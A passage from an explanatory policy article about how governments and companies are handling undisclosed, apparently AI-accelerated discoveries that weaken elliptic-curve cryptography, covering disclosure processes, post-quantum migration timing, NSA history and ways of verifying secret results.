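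A weakness in a mathematical method is hard to handle under both procedures, because no single maker is responsible for the method. Browsers, phones, cars, bank cards and factory controls all use elliptic curves, for example. Notifying everyone who must act would mean notifying the public, including attackers. There is also no patch, so operators have to replace the algorithm in every product. This can take years because many devices contain their own copy and some cannot accept updates. A 90-day deadline would make the attack public long before most operators had switched, but without a deadline it may stay secret indefinitely.

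Replacing encryption promptly protects future messages but not those already recorded, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a foreign government holds. The NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

The equities process also fits badly because officials designed it mainly for flaws that agencies find or buy, whereas companies made these discoveries. Under the charter, agreements with private partners may limit what the government can disclose, so a confidentiality agreement could effectively settle the question before the board discussed it. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, has the greatest interest of any agency in reading other people's messages. It also has reasons to favour disclosure, since American banks, contractors and officials depend on the same algorithms. Its instruction to military networks to hurry suggests it takes the defensive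 problem seriously.

### What operators can do without the details

The mathematician Michele Mosca has put the timing problem as a simple inequality. An operator is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how long until an attacker can break it. Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacement takes 5, and an attack becomes practical in 12. The sum is 15, so records that the clinic sends in the last three years before the switch will be readable too early. If the clinic can finish in two years, the sum falls to 12 and the records are just safe. (The numbers are invented.)

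A warning without details can shorten y, the time needed to replace vulnerable algorithms, and has already done so for some companies. Cloudflare, citing research accelerated by AI, moved its target for replacing all its older algorithms from 2029 to the end of 2027. It had planned to replace encryption before signatures, because recorded traffic is already at risk, but is now replacing both at once. Publishing the attack might shorten z, the time until attackers can break the older algorithms, for everyone, including operators who had not finished replacing them. This is the best argument for the agencies' decision to issue a warning without publishing the attack.

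It also helps that the remedy was public before the warning. NSA (2024) had already told operators, in published answers to their questions, to replace both RSA and elliptic curves, and had said that larger keys of the same kind would not be enough. An operator therefore does not need to understand the new discovery to list where it uses old algorithms, move its most valuable systems first, and require suppliers to make algorithms replaceable.

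The warning is much less useful for deciding how fast to migrate. Federal agencies already had deadlines, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives as the end of 2030 for new key-establishment methods on the most important systems, the end of 2031 for signatures on those systems, and 2035 for the rest. The joint statement gave no new dates. A water company planning to finish in 2034 doesn't know whether z has fallen to eight years or to one, so it can't tell whether to delay repairing its pumps to pay for new encryption.

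Operators also have to choose what to use during the transition. Many now run a "hybrid", which sets up a key with both an old algorithm and a new one, often an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, so that an attacker must break both. If Valsorda's guess is right, the undisclosed discoveries weaken the elliptic curve. Anthropic's papers have also slightly lowered confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM. The hybrid would still be far better than the elliptic curve alone, because the attack on ML-KEM is nowhere near practical. But an operator who needs the elliptic curve as a backup for 30 years would want to know that it may no longer be a strong one. Without guidance, an operator could also make things worse by moving from elliptic curves back to RSA because of an anonymous remark in a newspaper.

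Officials cannot easily publish a list of safe algorithms, because it would reveal by elimination which one is unsafe. The two sources who told the *Financial Times* that RSA-2048 survives reassured many people, but they also pointed mathematicians towards elliptic curves. The identity of the weak algorithm may not stay secret for long anyway. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses. Manufacturers released a repair together on 8 July, and he asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw for a month. One of them worked it out and published his guess 13 days later. Cryptographers in December 2026 can try to guess the weakness in a similar way, with help from AI models.

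### What outside experts cannot check

Cryptographers who have not seen the discoveries cannot tell whether the attacks work, how much computing they need, or whether the claim of "no immediate and widespread threat" is justified. Whitehouse's confirmation is some evidence that the finding is real, since it comes from another country's agency. But his centre is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that has worked closely with the NSA for decades, so his confirmation is not an independent check like the one the review group gave Anthropic's papers.

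As Soghoian understands it, the experts who do know have promised to keep quiet, and would risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. The best-informed people therefore have a personal reason not to correct a slightly misleading official statement. He also says that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, has been the most useful source of technical information, while NIST has contributed very little.

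The NSA's history gives experts reasons both to trust it and to suspect it. In the 1970s it influenced the design of DES, the first public American encryption standard, without explaining its reasons, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers published a powerful new attack, which DES turned out to resist unusually well. IBM's designers had known of the attack and kept it secret at the agency's request. The agency had also favoured a short key, which worried people with good reason. In the 2000s the NSA promoted a method of generating random numbers that became a NIST standard. NIST withdrew the method after reports in 2013 that the agency had planted a way to predict its output. In both cases, an outsider who received the agency's unexplained advice could not have told at the time whether it was good or bad.

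Distrust has practical effects. *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015), a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argued that the NSA had probably been exploiting weak settings of Diffie and Hellman's method while doing little to get them fixed. The agency had recommended moving to elliptic curves, but according to the post, such recommendations "tend to go unheeded" without an explicit justification or demonstration. An operator who followed that advice may now be using the algorithms that Valsorda suspects.

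Hours before the lattice papers appeared, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Legislators could use the briefing to learn which systems are at risk and whether the agencies have enough money to replace them. Few legislators could judge the mathematics, and they could not share a classified answer with an independent cryptographer.

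The review group would be better placed, since one of its stated purposes is to advise on how to disclose a break. A few of its members could examine the undisclosed results under an embargo and publish, in general terms, whether the attack is correct, whether it needs a quantum computer, and roughly how far it is from practical use. They would need to be free to disagree publicly with the government's assessment. The embargo would also need a date on which it ends unless someone justifies extending it. That date could be years away for the method and a few months away for the name of the algorithm.

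Researchers can also prove some cryptographic discoveries without revealing them. Someone who claims to have broken an algorithm can solve a published challenge problem that nobody could otherwise solve. If the attack exists only on paper, a "zero-knowledge proof" can sometimes convince a checker that a program has a claimed property while keeping the program secret. Attackers would learn from either method that success is possible, but the NSA has already told them that. An improvement that only brings a quantum attack a few years closer would be harder to demonstrate, and experts would probably still have to read it.

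Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had asked for something broader in November, before the warning. He wanted AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, because uncertainty could lead people to abandon sound schemes. Reports of failed attacks on the new standards would be especially useful, because operators are being told to adopt those standards quickly and the evidence for their security is mostly a record of attempts to break them.
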